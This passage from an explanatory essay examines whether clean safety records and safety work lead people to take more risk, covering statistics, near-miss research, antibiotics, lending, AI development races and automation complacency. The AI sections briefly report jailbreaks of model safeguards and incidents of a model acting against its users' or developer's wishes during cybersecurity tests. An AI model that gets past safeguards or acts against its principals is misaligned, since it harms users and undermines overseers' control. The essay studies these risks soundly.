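If this chance is 5%, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher p would make such a long clean run less than 5% likely. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate, and call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule when there are more than 30 cases. They wrote for surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths or even no complications from the new keyhole operations.

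*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has been harmed. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%. If the true risk of cardiac arrest were one in 50, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients.

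A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if nobody looked hard for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. These questions matter even more under reflexive erosion, because the harm arrives late or falls on somebody else. Reporting can also decline while the danger grows. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA catalogued its near-misses better when its leaders acted on what they said about safety. The shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003, launched during a period of low reporting.

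The rule of three fails when use changes the failure rate. Call the risks of the successive uses p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. If each is small, the chance of no failures is about

e^−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

A clean record then supports 95% confidence that the risks add up to no more than about 3, so their average is no more than 3/n. That is a limit on the average of the past, and the next use may be riskier than the average. How much riskier depends on the way the risk grows:

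- If it rises in equal steps from almost nothing, the upper limit for the next use is 6/n, only twice what the rule gives.
- If it doubles with every use, the next risk is slightly larger than all the earlier ones added together. The limit on their sum is 3, and since no probability can exceed 1, the record puts no limit on the next use at all.

The hospital's risk could easily go from steady to growing. If the six good months lead doctors to put slightly sicker patients in ordinary beds, the first 100 cases no longer represent the patients being treated there.

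### Two explanations for five clean years

Suppose a practice has gone five years without a disaster, and its risk either is a constant 1% a year or started at 0.1% and doubles every year. Under the constant risk, the chance of five clean years is 0.99⁵, or 0.951. Under the doubling risk, it is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984, or 0.969. The record therefore slightly favours the doubling risk, which would reach about 51% in the tenth year.

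The reason is that the doubling practice really is the safer one for its first four years. Somebody who began with even odds on the two explanations would have moved only to 50.5% for the doubling one after five clean years. The last column of this table gives that person's estimate of the risk in the year to come:

| Clean years so far | Chance of that record if the risk is constant | Chance of that record if the risk doubles | Next year's risk if it doubles | Next year's risk, after starting from even odds |
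|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.969 | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 7 | 0.932 | 0.878 | 12.8% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 0.914 | 0.570 | 51.2% | 20% |

By the ninth year, the record favours constant risk over doubling risk by 1.6 to 1. But although the doubling explanation becomes less credible, the danger it predicts grows much faster than its credibility falls, so the estimated risk keeps rising as the record gets longer.

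One could object that the example is contrived. For any clean record, however long, somebody can invent a hypothesis that fits it perfectly and predicts disaster next year. If we took all such hypotheses seriously, no record would ever count for anything. I think this objection is right. We can't learn from the record whether to start with even odds on doubling or one chance in a million, so we have to set those odds from what we know about how the practice works. Resistant bacteria that outgrow their competitors by a steady factor will produce roughly this kind of curve while they are rare, so a doctor has good reason to consider the doubling hypothesis, whereas nobody has proposed a similar mechanism for the surgeon's knot.

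### Why narrow escapes reassure people

A practice that is becoming more dangerous will often lead to near misses before a disaster. These should be useful warnings, but in experiments people tend to treat them as successes.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. In some versions of the story the mission succeeded, in some it failed, and in others only luck prevented a failure (a near-miss). Managers got similar ratings for near-misses and successes, and both sets of ratings differed significantly from those for failures. In further studies, people with information about a near-miss chose a riskier option than people without it. They felt the risk was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

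Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found the same pattern with floods and storms. Near-miss information made people less likely to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among those with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, the researchers varied the stated probability of hurricane damage, and near-miss information still strongly affected whether people would evacuate.

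The effect depends on how people interpret the near-miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used stories about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in the hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk when they saw the near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. When a storm turns away at the last moment, people tend to see a disaster that did not occur, but if it drops a tree beside the house, they probably see one that almost happened.

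Most research on whether people find near-misses more reassuring than alarming has used hypothetical stories, and evidence from real hazards is more mixed. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, therefore goes too far in calling the research "unequivocal" that near-misses are more reassuring. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a telephone survey of 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019, as the hurricane approached. The hurricane missed, and the researchers questioned 255 of the respondents again several months later. The average score for worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but people's estimates of the probability of a flood and the damage it would do had not changed significantly. This fits the idea that a near-miss changes how people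 feel more than how they estimate risk, but people would probably worry less once a storm had gone even if they drew no lesson from it.

Dillon, in *Close encounters*, also mentions Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's field study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave again. The studies of farmers cited in *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* also conflict. In some, a close call made farmers more careful, and in others it made them less careful.

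People can also become bolder without any narrow escape. Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, used virtual reality to take 160 people up to a plank several hundred feet in the air, 15 times each. They walked further out as the trials went on, while their anxiety and excitement declined, and those whose feelings faded fastest tended to increase their risk-taking fastest. But the plank was on a laboratory floor, and some participants may have learned that they could not fall, which would make their growing confidence correct.

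The same doubt applies outside the laboratory. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study of aftershock warnings following the Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had come through the earthquake without much damage tended to assume that later shocks would spare them too. Some may have correctly concluded that their houses were sturdy. But residents would be wrong to conclude this if they had escaped damage by luck, or if their houses had weakened since.

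### How the three cases compare

The three main cases differ in ways that affect how much a clean record is worth.

| | Antibiotics | Lending in calm times | Safety devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what adapts | Bacteria | Lenders and borrowers | Drivers and other users |
| How fast | Days in a patient, years in a population | Several years | Probably soon, if users can feel the protection |
| Is the change visible? | Yes, where laboratories test for it | Debt is, but thin margins are easy to miss | Speed is, but inattention is hard to see |
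| Who bears the cost? | Later patients, including people who never took the drug | Owners, lenders, other borrowers and taxpayers | Mostly the user, partly people nearby |
| Does it reverse? | Sometimes within a few years, sometimes hardly at all | Yes, but often through a crisis | Quickly, once people feel exposed |
| How strong is the evidence? | Strong that use breeds resistance | Moderate for calm before crises, weak for Minsky's drift among firms | Good for some offset, poor for a complete one |

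A safety record becomes much better evidence once it covers more time than adaptation to the practice takes. Researchers have followed seat belt laws for decades, so the figures probably already include most of drivers' response. Five good years with a new antibiotic are much weaker evidence, because resistant bacteria may still be too rare to notice. For banks, five calm years may be just long enough for the danger to build up.

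The offset is usually incomplete on the roads, perhaps because a driver who goes faster when wearing a seat belt is still risking her own life. She has a reason to stop speeding up well before she has used up the belt's protection. A bank's owners have less reason to hold back if taxpayers will cover part of the loss. Bacteria face no such restraint, since they aren't harmed when resistance makes a patient harder to treat. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense to check who bears the harm in other cases.

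The analogy with bacteria is weakest on the role of beliefs. Bacteria adapt without beliefs, but lenders and drivers respond to what they perceive, so they can respond too much, too little or not at all. A public warning could make lenders more careful, but it can affect bacteria only by changing what doctors and patients do.

This also limits which mathematical models carry over from one case to another. It is natural to assume that resistant bacteria double at a steady rate, because each resistant cell produces more resistant cells. Drivers who speed up don't have a similar reason to keep speeding up, and will probably settle at a pace that suits them. Finance is somewhere in between, because bold banks can outgrow cautious ones even if no banker becomes bolder.

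### When to leave a proven practice

Suspecting that the conditions that made a proven practice safe are eroding is not enough to justify abandoning it, because the alternative usually has no record. The alternative may be worse from the first day, or it may erode too, as happened with the malaria drug that replaced chloroquine in many places.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a choice of this kind. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up on scans) that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has had the reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. Bringing the limit down to the old agent's 0.15% would take 2,000 patients without a reaction.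 If the two agents were equally risky, the chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients would still be 78%.

Winkler and his co-authors object that the rule leaves out what radiologists already know. They start by assuming that the new agent is on average as risky as the old, with a 95% chance that its risk is less than five times as high. After 167 patients without incident, their estimate of its risk falls to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's. This apparently strong case for switching depends mostly on how little weight they gave the starting assumption, equivalent to only 28 patients. If they had given it the weight of 2,000, the same data would lower the estimate only to 0.14%. Reasonable people could disagree about the new agent until it has a longer record.

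Winkler and colleagues also warn that assuming the worst is not always cautious. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If her doctors had used the rule of three's upper limit for the rate of false alarms, they would have put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Using Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate, her chance was about 5%. Overestimating the risk of a false alarm would have led the doctors to underestimate the risk that she was ill. Similarly, someone who exaggerates how much less safe a familiar practice has become may rush into an untested one.

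Whether to abandon a practice after several clean years depends on how likely the doubling explanation seemed at the start. Suppose an untested alternative seems likely to carry a steady risk of 3% a year, and the aim is to have the lower risk in the coming year. Someone who began with even odds on the doubling explanation should switch after six clean years, when the estimated risk of the old practice reaches 3.7%. Someone who began by giving it a 5% chance should never switch, because their estimate of the risk peaks at about 2.6% around the tenth year, and a clean eleventh year would rule out the doubling explanation.

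The most useful evidence for deciding whether to act on a 5% suspicion is a direct measurement of the background condition, because it can worsen while the results still look good. A rising share of resistant bacteria is a reason to reconsider a drug even if nearly all of today's patients recover. Similarly, thinner capital is a reason to reconsider a bank's lending even if all its borrowers are paying on time.

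Evidence about what caused the condition to deteriorate also matters, mainly for deciding what to do next. If the condition has deteriorated most where people rely on the practice most, and recovers when they cut back, using the practice less should help. If something else is responsible, cutting back will not restore the condition, but the practice may still have become too dangerous to continue.

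The alternative then needs its own record under present conditions, which people can begin by trying it on a small scale beside the old practice. If the trials are independent and the risk is steady, 300 trials without harm bring the upper limit on its risk down to 1%. That could be enough to prefer it to a practice whose measured risk has risen to 3%, but not to one that still causes harm once in 1,000 uses.

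How much evidence to require before acting should depend on the harm done by waiting. If drivers are following too closely because of better brakes, a regulator can collect another year of data with little permanent loss. With an antibiotic, waiting gives resistant bacteria more time to lose the fitness disadvantage that would let the drug become effective again. Acting on weaker evidence makes sense for the antibiotic, especially if doctors can return to it later.

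## Does AI safety work lead developers to take more risk?

An AI developer with a better safety technique is like a driver with better brakes. The developer can build the systems it was already planning and have fewer accidents, or it can build something more powerful or release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

Safety work can also speed up AI for reasons that have little to do with attitudes to risk. A technique that makes a system more reliable usually makes it more useful, so customers pay more and the developer can spend the money on the next system. The best-known dispute in this area was mostly about this extra revenue, although people often cite it as an example of risk compensation.

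### The dispute over training from human feedback

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes an unreliable assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and further training teaches it to give more of the kinds they prefer. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a first step towards controlling more capable systems. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Some people who worried about AI safety concluded that the research had done more harm than good.

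In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the research. He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder problems until somebody had solved the basic ones, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually anyway. He also thought RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

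One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, which had attracted far less attention. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and said it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal, and that a free and convenient chat window explained much of the excitement. The critic put total investment at $200 to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept the implied increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that this would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16.

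Christiano's best argument is that others would have developed RLHF anyway, but that argument applies to its benefits as well as its harm. If he is right, early work on RLHF gained safety researchers some time and gave companies a sellable product somewhat sooner. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the researchers did with the time.

Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems. A model that has learned to give answers people like may look safe while its deeper faults remain, so its developer may trust it too much. Christiano replied that developers without RLHF would have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes. This part of the dispute does concern risk compensation. Settling it would require knowing whether OpenAI would have held back a less reliable chatbot, and neither side had evidence about that.

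### A model with one developer

A short economic model, which its author posted online for people working on existential risk, leaves out the money and looks only at risk compensation. Other people do an amount S of safety work. A developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely people use it. The chance that there is no catastrophe is

survival = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it. Survival is certain when capability, C, is zero, so zero stands for the most capable system that poses no risk.

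If there is a catastrophe, the developer's payoff is zero. If there isn't, its payoff is C + k, where k is how much better life without the risky system is than a catastrophe. The developer therefore wants to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Adding a little to C raises the second factor by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the first by a proportion 1/S. The developer should keep adding until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its best choice is therefore

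C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k. Putting this choice back into the first formula gives a survival chance of e^(k/S − 1), which falls as S rises if k is positive.

The table takes k as 1. In the last two columns, C cannot go above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Survival | Capability chosen, with a limit of 3 | Survival, with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
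| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.78 |

If the developer had kept C at 1 when safety work doubled from 2 to 4, survival would have risen from 0.61 to 0.78. Instead, the developer tripled C, and survival fell to 0.47. The increase in C offset about 178% of the gain that the extra safety work would have produced.

This choice is rational for the developer. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, because it values the extra capability more than the survival it gives up. Other people may object to this trade, especially if they would share in the catastrophe but not in much of the benefit. The result can be much worse if the developer makes a mistake. For example, if S is 2 but the developer believes it is 4, it will choose a C of 3, and the probability of survival will be 0.22.

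Whether safety work backfires depends on the value of k. If k is zero, the developer thinks life without the system is as bad as a catastrophe, so it has nothing to lose by building. It then sets C equal to S, and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anybody does. If k is positive, the developer has something to lose, and when S is low it prefers to build nothing dangerous. Safety work then draws it into an activity it would otherwise have avoided. For example, if aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would fly and very few people would die in crashes.

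Flying also shows why the limit on C matters. Once aeroplanes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements made each flight safer, because passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying. In the table, the developer reaches its limit when S is 4. After that, it can't use additional safety work to increase capability, so all of it goes into survival. But survival doesn't return to 0.61, its level when S was 2, until S reaches 6. For AI, the limit might come from a shortage of chips or customers, or from a law.

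The result also depends on the formula for survival. Because only the ratio of C to S matters, doubling the safety work lets the developer double C at the same risk. Safety work therefore makes it less risky to add capability, much as Peltzman thought safer cars made it less risky to drive fast. Some safety work may not have this effect. A method that makes today's chatbots safer but fails on much more powerful systems gives the developer no new reason to build those systems.

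Timing also matters. The model assumes the developer sees all the safety work before choosing, but in practice building a more capable system may take months or years. Until then, the safety work reduces risk in the ordinary way.

### What competition adds

A developer with rivals may take more risk than it would alone, because a more capable system can win the whole market. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, asked whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, explains that they may not. After a breakthrough, each company could offer the same performance at lower risk, but it could also accept more risk to try to outperform the others. In some cases, this competition cancels the entire safety benefit.

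In this model too, the answer depends on whether companies are already pushing performance as far as they can afford to. If they are, they can't respond to a safety improvement by pushing further, so any improvement reduces risk. If they are holding back out of caution, small improvements may only encourage them to push further, and total safety rises only after they reach the limit. Safety research can therefore help most when developers care least about safety, because they are then most likely to be at the limit already.

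The two models differ on whether safety work is likely to do net harm. In the single-developer model, it does net harm whenever k is positive and C is below its limit. Modeling Cooperation found that competition could produce the same result, but only under restrictive assumptions, and considered it highly unlikely in practice. One assumption is that the safety improvement works equally well at every level of performance. The single-developer model's survival formula includes a very similar assumption, which is a reason to distrust that model's more extreme results.

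Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a related problem, in which developers can buy more computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In their model, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

(computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

and performance is proportional to the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.75), or 0.84. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies them by 1.19. So a developer can spend twice as much on safety and still become more dangerous, if its systems become harder to control faster than its safety research improves.

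Economists returned to the subject in 2026, when several AI companies were calling for slower development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop. A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle safely, rises at a steady rate. There is no risk while both firms stay below it, but if either goes above it, there is some chance of a disaster that ends the profits of both.

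For example, suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race at top speed, and that the safety threshold rises at 60% of that speed. Keeping pace with the threshold then means growth of 6%, so the firms give up four percentage points. In the simplest version of the model, pacing together is worth more to them than racing together if the chance of disaster is above 4% a year. Now consider two kinds of safety work:

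- One makes development above the threshold less deadly, and cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 3% a year. Racing becomes the more profitable course. If the firms switch to it, the actual risk rises from zero to 3%.
- The other raises the threshold faster, at 80% of top speed. The firms now give up only two points of growth by pacing, so they have more reason to do it.

Safety work may lead developers to take more risk if it makes the consequences of going too fast less severe, but it encourages restraint if it raises the speed at which they can work safely. Actual research will often do some of both.

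Even when pacing would suit both firms, each may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that this can happen even when safety progresses very fast. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their latest systems from each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where firms decide when to stop. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do.

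*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a race over the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from the first to the second, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they could spend on capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1%. These figures illustrate a scenario, and several come from one group's judgement, so they are not forecasts.

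Gan also considers making every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%, partly because the model assumes diminishing returns, so five times the computing power produces safety knowledge only 1.6 times as fast. The labs also seem to respond by speeding up. By the model's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 46% if they had kept using half their computing power for capability research. This suggests that speeding up cancels about a quarter of the gain, which is similar to the partial offsets in studies of drivers.

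In all of these models, developers weigh risks against rewards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved them forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a player who won or tied the race would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

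Participants chose the unsafe option about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although risk compensation implies that they should choose it more often at 60%. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Their opponent's last move mattered more. In one analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move in reply. People who had fallen behind were also more inclined to take risks. These last comparisons were unplanned, so other experiments need to confirm them.

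If real developers behaved like this, making AI safer would lead them to take less extra risk than the models suggest, but it would do little to calm the race. In the experiment, though, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, which is an important difference from real AI development. Unsafe play also seemed more common when the maximum risk was only 10%, so people may respond to large differences in danger and ignore smaller ones.

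### Is there any restraint to lose?

When the model with one developer appeared, readers raised an objection that applies to most of this theory. Safety work can lead developers to take more risk only if they have been holding back, and at the time they did not seem to be holding back much. If a company is already building the most capable system it can afford and releasing it as soon as it works, better safety techniques make its systems safer but cannot lead it to take more risk.

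The model's author largely agreed about the present but expected the situation to change. Early systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear of an accident gave developers little reason to stop. Once a system could bring enormous benefits but also carries a serious risk, a developer might well hold it back, and safety work could then lead the developer to go ahead.

One of the critics accepted that this could happen but thought much safety research would still help. If developers disagree about how dangerous a system is, the one who sees the least danger will press ahead first. Research that measures risks can bring their views closer together. It may show that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought, and it gives developers a reason to be less careful only if it shows that the system is safer than they thought.

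Events in 2026 have weakened the objection, because one developer showed the kind of restraint assumed in the models. In April, Anthropic gave its AI system Claude Mythos Preview to only a limited group of organisations that defend or run important software, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough.

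Companies show much less sign of restraint in how fast they develop new systems. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the leaders of other American AI companies supported him. But each firm still has reason to fear that if it slows down alone, a rival will press ahead. Gan points out that the safety agreement six companies signed at the White House later that month sets no limit on the speed of development. For now, safety work seems more likely to change what companies release than how fast they build it.

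### The release of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the one it had restricted, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests, such as some about hacking or biology. When they detect one, an older and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, people competing for a reward failed to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on any topic, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

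Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique soon prompted the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic suspended access, then restored it on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic has kept the same arrangement for later versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products released in November as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which the company says "allows us to make it available to all users". Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

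This is unusually direct evidence that safeguards can lead to a wider release, since the developer gives them as the reason. But it doesn't show how large the offset was, or even that there was one, because we don't know what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. If it would have kept the model restricted, any harm the public version causes is a result of having good safeguards. If competition would have pushed it to release the model anyway, the safeguards only made that release safer.

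Suppose the first is true. The formula for seat belts then gives a rough idea of how good the safeguards have to be. If they stop 99% of harmful attempts, total harm stays the same when general release leads to 100 times as many attempts. The number of attempts could easily grow by more than that, because the earlier users were organisations that Anthropic had chosen, and very few of them would have been planning an attack. This calculation counts only attacks and leaves out the benefits of a public release to defenders and ordinary users.

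A safeguard can also reduce one danger but permit a release that increases another. The classifiers guard against people misusing the model, but do much less to stop the model itself from acting against the wishes of its users or developer. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to resemble Mythos 5 in this respect because the underlying model is the same. Similarly, HIV drugs do not protect against syphilis. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic released the model to the public anyway, which may have been reasonable for a risk it still considered low.

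Anthropic used only some of the improvement in its safeguards to allow wider use. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, Anthropic gave the safeguards a wider margin of error than it would have liked, which meant blocking some harmless requests. In the same release, it also began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities. A developer can evidently respond to better safeguards by taking more risk in some areas and less in others, so a single decision is weak evidence of how much added risk offsets the safety gain overall.

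### What would measure the offset

Researchers studying seat belts could compare crash tests with road deaths, but they have no equivalent of either for AI catastrophes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

Misuse is easier to study because it happens often enough to count. Researchers could compare the number of serious attacks that used a model before and after its general release, along with its number of users and how often its safeguards failed. The suspension of Fable 5 in June is a small natural experiment, since any attacks that depended on the model should have stopped. But the suspension lasted three weeks at most, and attackers may have switched to other models.

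Measuring the developer's side of the response needs different data, such as the time between each model's completion and its general release. If this time gets shorter as safeguards improve, and the models are no less capable, developers are probably using the added safety to release sooner. Outside tests can help show how capable each model was. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It had recorded its observations by 23 September, 47 days before the release. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, so a series of such judgements would be more convincing if the developer had no part in the wording.

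Better still, a developer could write down, before testing its safeguards, what it will do if they fail. It might commit to keeping the model restricted for a year, or admit that it would release the model within a month if a competitor did. An outside body could hold the document until the developer made its decision. This would supply the fact missing from the Fable case, which only the developer can provide.

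## Does a clean record lead people to check AI systems less?

Developers often answer worries about an AI system by promising that a person will check what it does. This safeguard can weaken without anyone choosing to take more risk. A supervisor who rarely finds a mistake checks less carefully and gets less practice at correcting mistakes, so they may miss the next one or correct it badly. Researchers call the decline in checking "automation complacency".

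Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, well before modern AI. Designers automate what they can and leave the human operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of only watching, the expert may perform like the novice, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

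Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks, and she expected operators to be bad at monitoring equipment that had worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the most spending on training. She also expected a problem to emerge later, because the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand and their successors would not have that experience.

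Checking a better AI system less may offset only part of the improvement, but it can also make the results worse than before. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in every 100 tasks and its reviewer catches 80% of them, so two get through. A new version makes only five mistakes, so one would get through if the reviewer still caught 80%. If the reviewer relaxes and catches 70%, 1.5 get through on average, which offsets half of the improvement. If the reviewer catches only 50%, 2.5 get through, more than with the old version.

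Some relaxation is sensible, since time spent checking a reliable system could go to something else. But people do not fully control how closely they watch. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a paper on AI in safety engineering, cites a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that traced complacency to how human attention works rather than to mere carelessness. If they are right, telling supervisors to be careful will not help much.

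### Doctors who got used to help

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Across 20 randomised trials, the software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of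 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

At face value, a hospital's adenoma detection rate rises by 8.1 percentage points in examinations with AI and falls by 6 in the others. The hospital would find adenomas in more patients overall only if it used the software in more than about 43% of examinations. The true threshold may be higher, because the trials exaggerated the software's benefit if the doctors in them had also become worse at working unaided.

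The drop may have other causes, though. The centres did not randomise patients between the two periods, and the mix of patients changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could affect how much they found. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, per examination in both periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

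A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
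| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss wears off some time after doctors stop using the software. In another experiment, doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when the software was on. A habit of waiting for the software to point things out would explain both results, and people could probably lose that habit faster than they could relearn a skill.

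But the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

Some cars can steer and control their speed on a main road, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, lent people such cars and observed how their driving changed over time. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. By then they were also more than 12 times as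 likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

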